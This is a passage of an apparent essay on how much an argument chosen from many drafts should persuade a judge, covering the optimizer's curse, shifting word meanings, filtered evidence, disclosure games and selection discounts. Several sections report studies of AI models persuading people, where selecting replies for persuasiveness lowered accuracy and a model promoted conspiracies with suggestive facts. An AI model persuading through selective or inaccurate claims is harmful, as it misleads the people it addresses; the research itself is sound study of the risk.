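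The formula fails if the drafts are not independent, and drafts from one source rarely are. If all 5,000 are paraphrases of a single argument, they pass or fail together, and the arguer's chance of finding one that passes is still one in a thousand. If they consist of 50 different arguments with a hundred paraphrases each, the chance is about 5%. The expected number of successes is five whether or not the drafts are independent, but when the drafts resemble each other, the successes are concentrated in a few searches and most searches find none.

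Drafts can also be related because they share a conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the judge is open to arguments for fixing K, in which case each draft has a 1 in 500 chance of passing, and a 50% chance that the judge is so opposed that no draft can pass. Each draft's overall chance is still 1 in 1,000, but 5,000 drafts now give the arguer only about a 50% chance of success, and writing more would barely raise it. Differences in quality don't hurt the arguer in this way if the drafts are independent. If their average chance of passing is still 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 passes is 99.3% or higher.

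The arguer must also be able to tell which draft will pass. If the adviser tried thousands of arguments on the judge, the judge would surely become suspicious, so the adviser needs another way to predict the judge's reaction, such as practising on a similar person or on an AI model trained on the judge's past verdicts. Some drafts that pass this test will still fail with the judge.

### The optimizer's curse

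If several drafts pass, the adviser will present the one that looks best, and there is a good chance that it looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) identified this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An executive who chooses the investment with the highest estimated value will tend to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. This happens because an investment is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

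The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures for the case where all the options are equally good. On average, the top estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by about two with 30. If the errors follow a bell curve, the figure is about 2.7 for 200 options and 3.7 for 5,000, so the exaggeration grows more and more slowly as the search gets larger.

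To apply this to arguments, let a draft's *quality* be how strongly it really supports the conclusion, and let its *score* be how strong it looks to the judge. The score is the quality plus some *noise*, which stands for the judge's errors. We measure all three from their averages. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

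If quality and noise vary equally, the expected quality is half the score. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and the adviser picks the best-looking of 200 drafts. On average, its score will be about 3.9 and its quality about 1.9. The search does find a better argument than most, but its advantage is only half as large as it looks. If the drafts vary less in quality, as we might expect when the conclusion is false, the judge should shrink the score further. If the noise has four times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is only a fifth of the score.

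A judge who knows these variances has what statisticians call a correct prior and can remove the bias completely, no matter how many drafts the adviser rejected. Drafts that score 3.9 have an average quality of about 1.9 whether or not 199 others scored lower.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which some estimates are less reliable than others. There are ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first is labeled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60 and can be wrong by up to 19 coins. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine of the boxes with unreliable labels contain 45 coins. For the same reason, a search for the best-looking argument will tend to lead to subjects where the judge's reactions are least reliable, even if the arguer doesn't know which subjects those are.

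An arguer who knows the judge's weaknesses can defeat the correction. Suppose the adviser learns that this judge overrates every argument about rights by two points, and so drafts 200 arguments about rights. The best of them will score about 5.9, which the judge halves to expect a quality of 2.9, but the real average is still 1.9. Halving the score works for arguments in general, but not for arguments chosen because this judge overrates them. To correct for that, the judge would have to know as much about their own weaknesses as the adviser does.

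### Words that change their meaning

Some drafts pass because the judge doesn't notice that they are invalid. Parfit's spectrum argument may be one of these. Its premise is that for any population of people with equally good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be slightly less worth living. Broome points out that this premise has two readings. Both say that for every population, greater numbers can outweigh some reduction in welfare, but the size of that reduction can vary between populations on the first reading and is the same for all of them on the second.

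The weaker reading is easier to believe, but the Repugnant Conclusion follows only from the stronger one. On the weaker reading, welfare could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving its distance from 50 each time and never reaching it. The two readings differ in whether "for every population" comes before or after "there is a reduction", and Broome argues that we can't expect intuition to react reliably to so subtle a difference. Some philosophers find the stronger reading plausible in its own right. Thomas's proof makes that reading explicit by assuming a finite number of welfare levels, so that version of the argument is valid. But even specialists can miss a gap in a proof. Thomas also found a mistake in the sixth of the impossibility theorems, the one Arrhenius favoured, and could repair it only by slightly weakening the conclusion.

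The adviser could produce a similar gap with a single verb, by making the argument about "securing" K. The premises about rights are most plausible if securing a moral code means teaching it well and writing it into law. The premise that K will govern later people only if the present generation secures it now is most plausible if securing means making revision impossible. A judge who approves the premises one at a time can read the word in whichever way makes each premise true, and may not notice that no single reading makes them all true.

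The adviser doesn't have to plan this. When "secure" has one clear meaning throughout a draft, one of the premises looks doubtful and the adviser throws the draft away, so the draft that survives is one where the meaning shifts unnoticed and every premise looks fine. Selecting for approval therefore favours ambiguities that the judge can't see, just as it favours errors in the judge's estimates. The judge could expose this ambiguity by asking the adviser to define "secure", but has no reason to ask about a word that seems clear.

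### How much arguments differ in persuasiveness

A search would gain the arguer little if arguments for the same conclusion were about equally persuasive. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) tested 336 short arguments about 12 British political issues, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. They wrote one argument for and one against each proposal in each of 14 rhetorical styles, borrowing from parliamentary debates where they could. They then showed pairs of arguments to 3,317 people and asked which was more persuasive, collecting 13,268 comparisons.

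Appeals to expertise did best on average, while metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives did worst. But arguments in the same style differed much more than the styles differed on average. Some comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments, and others were among the weakest. An arguer therefore can't just choose a style and has to test individual arguments. The results of those tests should carry over fairly well to other audiences, because people of different ages, education and voting records tended to find the same arguments strong.

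People can be wrong about what persuades them, so Blumenau and Lauderdale also measured opinions directly, with 6,600 new participants. Some read the strongest arguments for a proposal and the weakest against it, and others read the weakest for and the strongest against. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group, and the gap was more than ten points on six of the 12 issues. These are large effects for a choice among only 14 arguments on each side. But the researchers picked the arguments for both sides, and an arguer who controls only one side should expect a smaller effect.

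Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested something closer to the search described here. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, AI models tried to persuade people in conversation. The researchers trained a *reward model*, a second AI model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In some conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment, and the person saw only the one the reward model rated highest.

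With open-source models, this selection increased the change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. The smallest model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4.5. It was undetectable in the second experiment, 0.8 points in the third, and 0.6 points with the two combined. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

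An arguer with more resources could probably do better. The reward model selected only among replies that followed the same instructions, so it could not select, say, a story over a list of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a likely lower bound for this reason. The model also selected from 12 or 20 candidates rather than thousands. A larger search would bring only limited gains, though, because the best candidate improves slowly as the number of candidates grows and because the reward model makes errors.

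Selection also reduced the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had designed the reward model to favour falsehoods. The falsehoods may not have added to the models' persuasiveness, since telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive replies tended to contain more factual claims, which may have introduced the extra errors.

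### Conclusions that resist

A search can't find a plausible argument for some conclusions, because the judge already has much better evidence against them than any argument can supply in their favor. For example, a well-known piece of algebra seems to prove that 2 equals 1 by dividing by zero. A pupil may accept every line, but will conclude that there is a mistake somewhere, not that arithmetic is wrong. Such a judge can also use Adams's bound as a warning, at least about short arguments. If the judge is right to have a credence of only 0.01 in a conclusion, the premises of any valid five-premise argument for it deserve an average credence of at most about 0.8.

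False claims about matters of fact also become harder to support if someone checks the premises. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI model argued either for or against conspiracy theories. When told to use only accurate information, the model remained as effective at debunking the theories but became much less effective at promoting them, partly because it sometimes didn't try to. Its arguments for the theories still raised belief somewhat, apparently because it could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context.

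Moral conclusions have less protection of this kind. A fact-checker can test the claim that a building collapsed at a certain speed, but not the claim that an act is right if it benefits people and violates nobody's rights. The judge usually has to rely on intuition for such premises, and the arguer exploits this by searching for premises that seem intuitively right. A search for an argument is therefore most likely to succeed in moral philosophy, whether or not the conclusion is true.

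True conclusions often don't have shorter arguments than false ones. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes more than a hundred pages, while a fallacious proof that 2 equals 1 takes a few lines. The variety of the arguments for a conclusion is a better guide to whether it is true. A valid argument for a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so a judge will accept it only by mistaking a false premise for a true one. Several arguments for a false conclusion can all depend on the same mistake, but if they have no premises in common, each needs a mistake of its own. Arguments for a true conclusion don't need any such mistake, because all their premises can be true.

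The two proofs of the Repugnant Conclusion are a good test because they share only one principle, Egalitarian Dominance, which hardly anyone would give up. Someone who accepts that principle and rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must reject both Quantity and either Dominance Addition or Inequality Aversion. Rejecting two principles is harder than rejecting one, which counts somewhat in the Repugnant Conclusion's favour. But a judge who is wrong about one plausible moral principle may well be wrong about two, and an arguer with thousands of drafts can look for both mistakes.

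## Filtered evidence: what a true but selected statement shows

An arguer can mislead a judge with true statements alone by choosing which ones to make. *Filtered evidence* is true information that someone chose to pass on because of what it supports. Suppose the judge doubts the adviser's first premise, that later people are better off under K. The adviser replies that three towns adopted K and life improved in all of them. This is good evidence if only three towns adopted K, but poor evidence if thirty did and the adviser picked the three successes, even though the reply is true in both cases.

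In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a salesman who may leave things out but may not lie, selling a box that might contain a diamond. The salesman says that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer seemingly has to become more confident that there is a diamond inside. But if boxes carry enough different signs, the salesman can always find some favourable ones to mention, and could make the buyer believe anything.

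The way out is to notice that the buyer has learned two things: the box has a blue stamp, and the salesman chose to mention it. The buyer should update on both. In general, a judge who hears a speaker say X should ask how probable it was that *this speaker would say X*, and not just how probable X was. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The rule for filtered evidence is then

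odds after = odds before × P(speaker says X, if the claim is true) / P(speaker says X, if the claim is false).

Odds are another way to write credences. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1.

### Three game-show hosts

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show. There are three doors, and $100,000 is behind one of them. A contestant picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, which leads to an empty room, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 3. Whether to switch depends on how the host decides which door to open:

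- *The host always opens another door and always reveals an empty room.* If the money is behind door 3, the host had to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, the host had a free choice and, choosing at random, would have opened door 2 only half the time. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1, and the contestant should switch.
- *The host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it.* An empty room is then equally probable whether the money is behind door 1 or door 3, so switching makes no difference.
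- *The host opens a door only if the contestant has picked the right one.* The money is certainly behind door 1, and the contestant should stay.

The contestant sees the same empty room whichever host opens the door. Someone who updates only on room 2 being empty will always conclude that the other two rooms are equally likely to hold the prize, which is correct only for the host who always opens door 2. According to Yudkowsky, many people get the standard version wrong for this reason.

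### Three heads out of ten

The same essay describes a coin that favours either heads or tails by 2 to 1, with each bias equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says that almost any level of confidence that the coin favours heads could now be right, depending on why the speaker named those flips. The blogger Zack Davis works through two possible reasons in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*.

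If the speaker picked the three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed, the report is as strong evidence as watching the flips would be. Each head is twice as probable with a heads bias as with a tails bias, so three heads multiply the odds of a heads bias by 8. The listener's credence in a heads bias rises from 0.5 to 8/9, or about 0.89.

If the speaker names every head, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. The three heads multiply the odds by 8 and the seven tails divide them by 128, which leaves odds of 1 to 16. The credence falls to 1/17, or about 0.06.

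A speaker who wants the listener to believe in a heads bias would probably follow neither policy. Suppose this speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, choosing at random if there are more. The listener then learns only that ten flips produced at least three heads. The probability of that is 0.997 with a heads bias and 0.701 with a tails bias, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.42 and the listener's credence in a heads bias rises to about 0.59.

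Small details of the policy can matter a great deal. If the speaker always names the *first* three heads, the report implies that the other six of the first nine flips were tails, and the credence drops to 1/9. The number of flips matters too. For the speaker who names three heads at random whenever possible, the same report has these effects:

| Flips the speaker made | Credence in a heads bias after hearing of three heads |
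|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.50 |

After 20 flips, even a coin that favours tails will almost certainly have produced three heads, so the report is nearly worthless as evidence. The adviser's three successful towns are like the three heads. The judge can't tell how much the towns show without knowing how many towns tried K and how the adviser chose among them.

### Getting the speaker's policy wrong

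Davis points out that selective reporting cannot mislead an ideal reasoner who knows the reporter's policy, but can badly mislead one who is mistaken about it. A listener who thinks the speaker picked the flips beforehand, when the speaker names every head, will have a credence of 0.89 where it should be 0.06. With enough flips, the speaker can make the error as large as they like. In Davis's example, a coin lands heads 99% of the time, so ten thousand flips will include about a hundred tails. A reporter whom the listener wrongly trusts to be impartial could list only those and make the coin seem strongly biased towards tails.

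Often the listener isn't sure what the speaker's policy is. Suppose it is equally likely that the speaker chose three flips at random beforehand and that the speaker names every head. The listener then has to average the likelihoods for the two policies, and the credence comes out at about 0.51. It is so close to even because three reported heads are strong evidence for opposite conclusions under the two policies, and the two effects almost exactly cancel.

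Comparing several reporters helps if only one of them is selective, since that one's reports will differ from the others'. Davis worries more that many well-meaning people will leave out the same facts, perhaps because their community punishes anyone who mentions too many of them. These people's reports will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

Davis's partial remedy is for speakers to be open about how they select evidence, on the grounds that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". Someone who announces "I will name three heads if I can find them" does no harm, because the listener can work out that the credence should be 0.59. But one reader replied that announcing which subjects one avoids may be especially risky just as those subjects become controversial.

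### Why silence can count as bad news

Listeners can also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Economists study this with *disclosure games*, also called persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes them as games in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do. The seller can withhold information but can't fake it.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, in a simple game of this kind, the seller ends up revealing everything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) summarises the reasoning. For example, suppose each furnace seller has a certificate grading the furnace from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and buyers pay in proportion to the grade they expect. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. Buyers would then expect a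 2 on average from the silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. Buyers can then assume that any silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Buyers in this example learn the truth even though every seller wants to exaggerate, and they don't need a rival to expose anyone. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common assumption that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically and knows both what the relevant facts might be and what the parties want. For a decision maker without that skill or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although it helps if the parties' interests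 are sufficiently opposed.

Real audiences often don't meet this standard. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* notes that in experiments, senders frequently withhold bad news and receivers stay too optimistic about what senders leave out.

### When nobody knows what the speaker could have shown

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. In a variant that the accounting researcher Ronald Dye published in 1985, some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of the furnace sellers never had their furnaces graded, and their furnaces are of average quality. Sellers with a 3 or more still show their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and hide among the sellers who have none. Buyers expect a grade of about 2.57 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 1 gets much more than the furnace is worth. The sellers with no certificate lose out, because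 their furnaces are worth a 3 on average and they cannot prove that they have nothing to hide. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling also fails in several later models when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

It can fail for other reasons too. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists evidence that is only partly verifiable, which leaves some senders with no message that would set them apart from worse ones. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is possible only if revealing information never costs more than the information is worth. The audience may also have few options. If buyers can only take or leave a furnace at a fixed price, and will take it if they expect at least a 3, all sellers can stay silent and still make a sale. The decision about K also has only two options, to fix it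 or not, so an adviser who already has enough support gains nothing by showing more.

Not knowing how much evidence an adviser has matters most when the adviser has a great deal. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender with a large dataset who can drop observations but can't invent any. The sender's best strategy is imitation, which means deleting observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a more favourable world. For example, 300 flips of a coin that favours tails by 2 to 1 will produce about 100 heads and 200 tails. If the sender deletes 150 of the tails, the remaining 100 heads and 50 tails are what we would expect from 150 flips of a coin that favours heads by 2 to 1. A receiver who knows that there were 300 flips will see that half are missing, but one who doesn't know this can't find anything wrong with the data.

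In Gao's model, receivers are somewhat sceptical of every dataset that could be the result of trimming. This hurts senders who have good news but little data, since they are doubted even though they disclose everything. The senders who gain are those with bad news and plenty of data to trim. The more certain the receiver is about how much data there was, the less senders can hide, and if the receiver knows the exact amount, senders disclose everything.

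A speaker who volunteers some unfavourable evidence isn't necessarily being candid. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) studies an expert who has a set of arguments, each favouring one of two options, and who can present any of them but cannot prove that there are no others. In every equilibrium (a stable pattern of play in which neither side gains by changing its strategy), a biased expert includes some arguments against the preferred option. These arguments are separate items, like the coin flips. An argument built from premises raises further questions, because a judge can see all of its steps and still not know how the arguer found it.

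The speaker may also be able to produce new evidence in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who commits to one public experiment but can then secretly run more and publish only the results that help. Drug companies are in a similar position when they run trials after a drug is approved. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials had their results reported within the year required by law.

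If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender can prove that it isn't hiding anything. For example, a laboratory known to have the capacity for exactly five can run five that reveal nothing and publish all five results. But this doesn't work if the laboratory might have been able to run a sixth. Dai and colleagues show that sufficient uncertainty about the sender's capacity can also leave the sender worse off, because the receiver suspects hidden results that may not exist. An adviser whose capacity to draft arguments is unknown has the same problem, because even showing the judge two hundred drafts, good and bad, can't prove that there wasn't another.

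### Damned by faint praise

A weak point in favour of a conclusion can make the conclusion less credible. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of a reference letter for James, a student who wants to study mathematics. If his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite, most readers will think less of his chances, because a teacher who had good things to say about his mathematics would surely have said them.

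Harris and colleagues express this with one inequality. Let h be the claim that James is good at maths, and n the event that the letter doesn't mention his ability. Faint praise lowers the reader's credence in h if P(n | h) < P(n | not h) and the praise is too weak to make up the difference. Suppose the teacher would mention James's talent 80% of the time if he had any, and would politely say nothing if he didn't. A reader's credence in h should then drop from 0.6 to about 0.23 when the letter doesn't mention it. If the teacher has no idea how good James is at maths, the two probabilities are equal and the omission is not evidence either way.

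To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 95 students an application form for James and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept him for mathematics. Some then read a letter saying that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Ratings fell if the letter came from his maths teacher, but not reliably if it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability at length, the same remark raised his rating. The difference between teacher and tutor was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, but the difference between the teacher's two letters was much clearer.

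Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied the same effect in a game where the strength of the evidence is easy to measure. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more than five inches. A contestant who wants the judge to say "longer" can see all the sticks and reveals one. Suppose it is six inches long. If the contestant picked it at random, it is mild evidence for "longer". But if the contestant showed the longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches. If every whole number of inches is equally likely for each stick, the chance that the average is above five is then less than 3%, compared with about 54% for a stick picked at random.

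The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, and later acted as judges. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for the others stayed at 50. This pattern is consistent with people reasoning about the contestant's choice. However, Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations and didn't assign them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even the participants who expected the strongest evidence reacted much less strongly than the 3% figure would justify.

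In the simulations, evidence never backfires if the listener thinks the speaker chose it without regard to what it supports. The more biased the listener takes the speaker to be, the stronger evidence can be and still backfire. If the listener is sure the speaker will show the best evidence available, even an eight-inch stick slightly lowers the listener's credence in "longer", because it rules out any nine-inch sticks.

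### Some manipulation helps the evaluator

Selection by a biased speaker doesn't always leave the audience worse informed. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, analyse a researcher who wants a regulator to approve a treatment. The treatment's effect is either 0 or 1 for everyone in Milan and, separately, either 0 or 1 for everyone in Copenhagen. Patients' health without treatment is also 0 or 1. All these possibilities are equally likely. The researcher treats one patient and reports the patient's health afterwards, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The regulator approves the treatment if its expected effect, averaged over the two cities, is at least as large as its cost.

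Without manipulation, a result of 2 shows that the treatment works in the city where the trial took place, and leaves an even chance that it works in the other. The expected average effect is therefore 0.75. Di Tillio and colleagues consider three ways the researcher could improve the odds of a good result. In *selective sampling*, the researcher secretly learns whether the treatment works in one city, and holds the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. In *selective assignment*, the researcher learns how healthy one patient is, and treats that patient if they are healthy and someone else if they aren't. In *selective reporting*, the researcher runs a trial in each city and publishes the better result. The regulator knows which kind of manipulation is possible and takes it into account.

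If the treatment's cost is 0.7, only a result of 2 can persuade the regulator. Their formulas then give these figures:

| Researcher's method | Chance of a result of 2 | Expected effect given a result of 2 | Regulator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 25% | 0.75 | 0.013 |
| Selective sampling | 38% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Selective assignment | 38% | 0.75 | 0.019 |
| Selective reporting | 44% | 0.71 | 0.006 |

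Selective assignment helps this regulator because a patient's health can only reach 2 if the treatment works, and choosing healthier patients makes a working treatment more likely to produce that result. Selective sampling harms the regulator because a good result is weaker evidence that the treatment works in the other city when the researcher has looked for a favourable one. At this cost it also harms the researcher, since no result is good enough to win approval. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis, and both sides would gain from a procedure that made the manipulation impossible.

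The pattern reverses for a lenient regulator who approves unless the evidence is bad. At a cost of 0.3, for instance, selective sampling helps the regulator, because a bad result from a researcher who looked for the more favourable city shows that the treatment works in neither city. Selective assignment hurts the regulator, because healthy patients make a useless treatment look good enough to approve.

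*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results taken at random. Which is more informative depends on how the data are distributed. If ten measurements of the same quantity have errors that follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten varies about 0.6 times as much as a single measurement. An evaluator who knows that it is the highest of ten can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more accurate estimate than a random measurement would give. Without knowing how many measurements there were, the evaluator can't tell how much to subtract.

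### Using "it was filtered" as an excuse

Yudkowsky warns, as he does with his story about the brakes, against using the point about filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. If a contrary argument annoys you, you probably know the dispute already and have heard the best points on your own side. You learn nothing new when the speaker leaves them out, and you have no reason to assume there are other facts in your favour that you haven't heard. The facts the speaker did mention still count. Yudkowsky thinks suspicion is appropriate when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

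In the coin example, a listener who watched all ten flips can count the heads, so it doesn't matter which three the speaker named. A listener who saw none of them has to consider the speaker's policy, but still shouldn't ignore the report. Ignoring it would mean keeping a credence of 0.5, which is too low if the speaker names three heads whenever possible and much too high if the speaker names every head.

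## How much a selected argument should move a judge

The salesman who mentions the blue stamp tells the buyer a fact that the buyer couldn't see. The adviser's argument for fixing K may contain no such fact. The judge already knew that moral codes drift and that people not yet born have no other code to lose, and could have put the five premises together without help. The judge learns instead that somebody searched for an argument for fixing K and found one that passes inspection. How much this should move the judge depends on how often such a search would succeed if fixing K were right, compared with how often it would succeed if fixing K were wrong.

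A judge can learn from an argument as a mathematician learns from a proof, even though the proof only draws out what the axioms already implied. A perfect reasoner, who sees at once everything that follows from what they know, would learn nothing from the adviser, because they would already know which arguments exist.

### A model of the search

Suppose the adviser writes N independent drafts and presents one if any of them passes the judge's inspection. Each draft passes with probability a if the conclusion is true, and with probability b if it is false. The likelihood ratio of hearing an argument that passes is then

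[1 − (1 − a)^N] / [1 − (1 − b)^N].

Suppose a is 0.02, b is 0.002, and the judge starts with a credence of 0.2, as in the running example.

| Drafts | Likelihood ratio if one passes | Credence if one passes | Credence if none passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.16 | 0.22 | under one in a million |

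The *discount* is the weight an argument loses because someone selected it. If the adviser tries only one draft and it passes, that is strong evidence, because a draft is ten times as likely to pass if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Choosing from 200 drafts cuts this likelihood ratio from 10 to 3. With a thousand drafts, the adviser is almost certain to find one that passes if the conclusion is true and 86% likely to find one if it is false, so a passing draft is very weak evidence.

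The last column shows that the more drafts the adviser writes, the more it counts against the conclusion if all of them fail. An adviser who always has to report the outcome therefore can't expect to raise the credence of a judge who knows a, b and N. Averaged over success and failure, the judge's credence stays at 0.2 however long the search is. In practice, advisers who find nothing tend to keep quiet, and the judge may never hear that there was a search. A failed search also counts against the conclusion only if the arguer was really trying. A commenter under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that if listeners treated a weak case as evidence for the other side, a clever arguer could deliberately argue badly for the side they oppose.

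Knowing more about the search can greatly change how far an argument should move a judge. In the earlier example, only one of the adviser's 200 drafts passed. A judge who learns only that at least one passed should have a credence of 0.43, but a judge who learns that exactly one passed should have a credence of 0.06, well below the starting point. The expected number of passing drafts is about four if fixing K is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so exactly one pass is much more likely if it is wrong. With two passes, the credence should be about 0.4, and with three, 0.87.

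The number of rejected drafts matters here because all the drafts bear on the same conclusion, so the failures are evidence about it too. With the optimizer's curse, a judge with a correct prior could ignore that number, because the judge was correcting an estimate of one draft's quality, which the quality of the others did not affect.

By Adams's bound, a judge who settles on 0.43 for the conclusion must also lower the average credence in the premises from 0.9 to about 0.885 or less. The judge has a reason to do so even without finding fault with any particular premise, because the adviser picked these five for the judge's approval and would have picked others if the judge's mistakes had been different.

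### Numbers that nobody knows

A real judge has none of these figures. The adviser may not have kept track of N, and has a motive to understate it. Measuring a and b would require collecting many arguments for conclusions already known to be true or false, and no such collection exists for questions like fixing K. Drafts from one source are also rarely independent, so the search may be much shorter than it looks, and the failed drafts are weaker evidence.

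A judge who is unsure of N should weight each possible value by its probability given that the adviser has presented a passing argument. Suppose the judge initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to have written one draft or a thousand. A single draft will hardly ever pass, but a thousand nearly always include one that does, so an adviser who presents a passing argument is over 99% likely to have written a thousand. The judge's credence should therefore be about 0.23, much closer to the 0.22 for a thousand drafts than to the 0.71 for one.

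Medical research has the same problem with better-known numbers. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, uses the same formula for a question that several teams study separately. The teams correspond to drafts, a study's power to detect a real effect corresponds to a, and its false positive rate, usually 5%, corresponds to b. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which really affect the risk of schizophrenia. If one study with 60% power links a variant to the disease, the link becomes 12 times as probable as before. If ten teams run the study and at least one finds a link, his formula makes it only about 2.5 times as probable. (The paper itself prints 1.5, apparently a slip.)

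Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, accept that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. A pass-or-fail model of arguments is open to a similar complaint, because it gives the same weight to an argument that barely satisfied the judge as to one the judge couldn't fault after a month of trying.

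Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. They cite a survey in which only six of 166 gene associations studied three or more times held up consistently. A judge can apply the same idea by asking for a second argument. If at least two of the adviser's 200 drafts pass, the likelihood ratio is about 15 instead of 3, and the credence rises to 0.79. This works only if the two arguments could fail separately. A longer search also weakens the evidence, and with 1,000 drafts, two passing arguments give a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

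### The case for no discount

Logicians warn against the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by its merits. A proof is no less correct because the mathematician badly wanted the theorem to be true. On this view, a judge who can examine the argument has no use for facts about the arguer.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives a version of this in terms of probability. A famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it is sensible to believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then make full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears, provided the listener knows enough to follow the arguments.

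He explains the change with a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If all we know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night makes no further difference, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler *screens off* knowledge of the time. Similarly, a true claim tends to have good arguments, and these arguments lead experts to believe it. Once the listener knows the arguments, the expert's belief adds nothing:

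P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Yudkowsky's essay is about a speaker's credentials, but its reasoning also applies to motives. If the judge knows exactly how well the five premises support fixing K, it does not matter whether the adviser wrote one draft or two hundred. In the model of the search, a perfect check makes b equal to zero, so a draft for a false conclusion never passes, and any draft that passes is conclusive, whatever N is.

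The judge observes only how good the argument seems, not how good it is. Someone indoors who hears a hiss may conclude that the sprinkler is on, but the hiss could come from a leaking pipe, so it still helps to know whether it is night. Likewise, the adviser's motive and the length of the search still matter because they bear on whether the argument seems good because it is good, or because the adviser looked for one that would seem good. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*. Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* describes someone who evaluates statistical data correctly and then receives misleading evidence of having made a mistake. A judge who learns about a search may be in the same position, since a long search can produce a sound argument.

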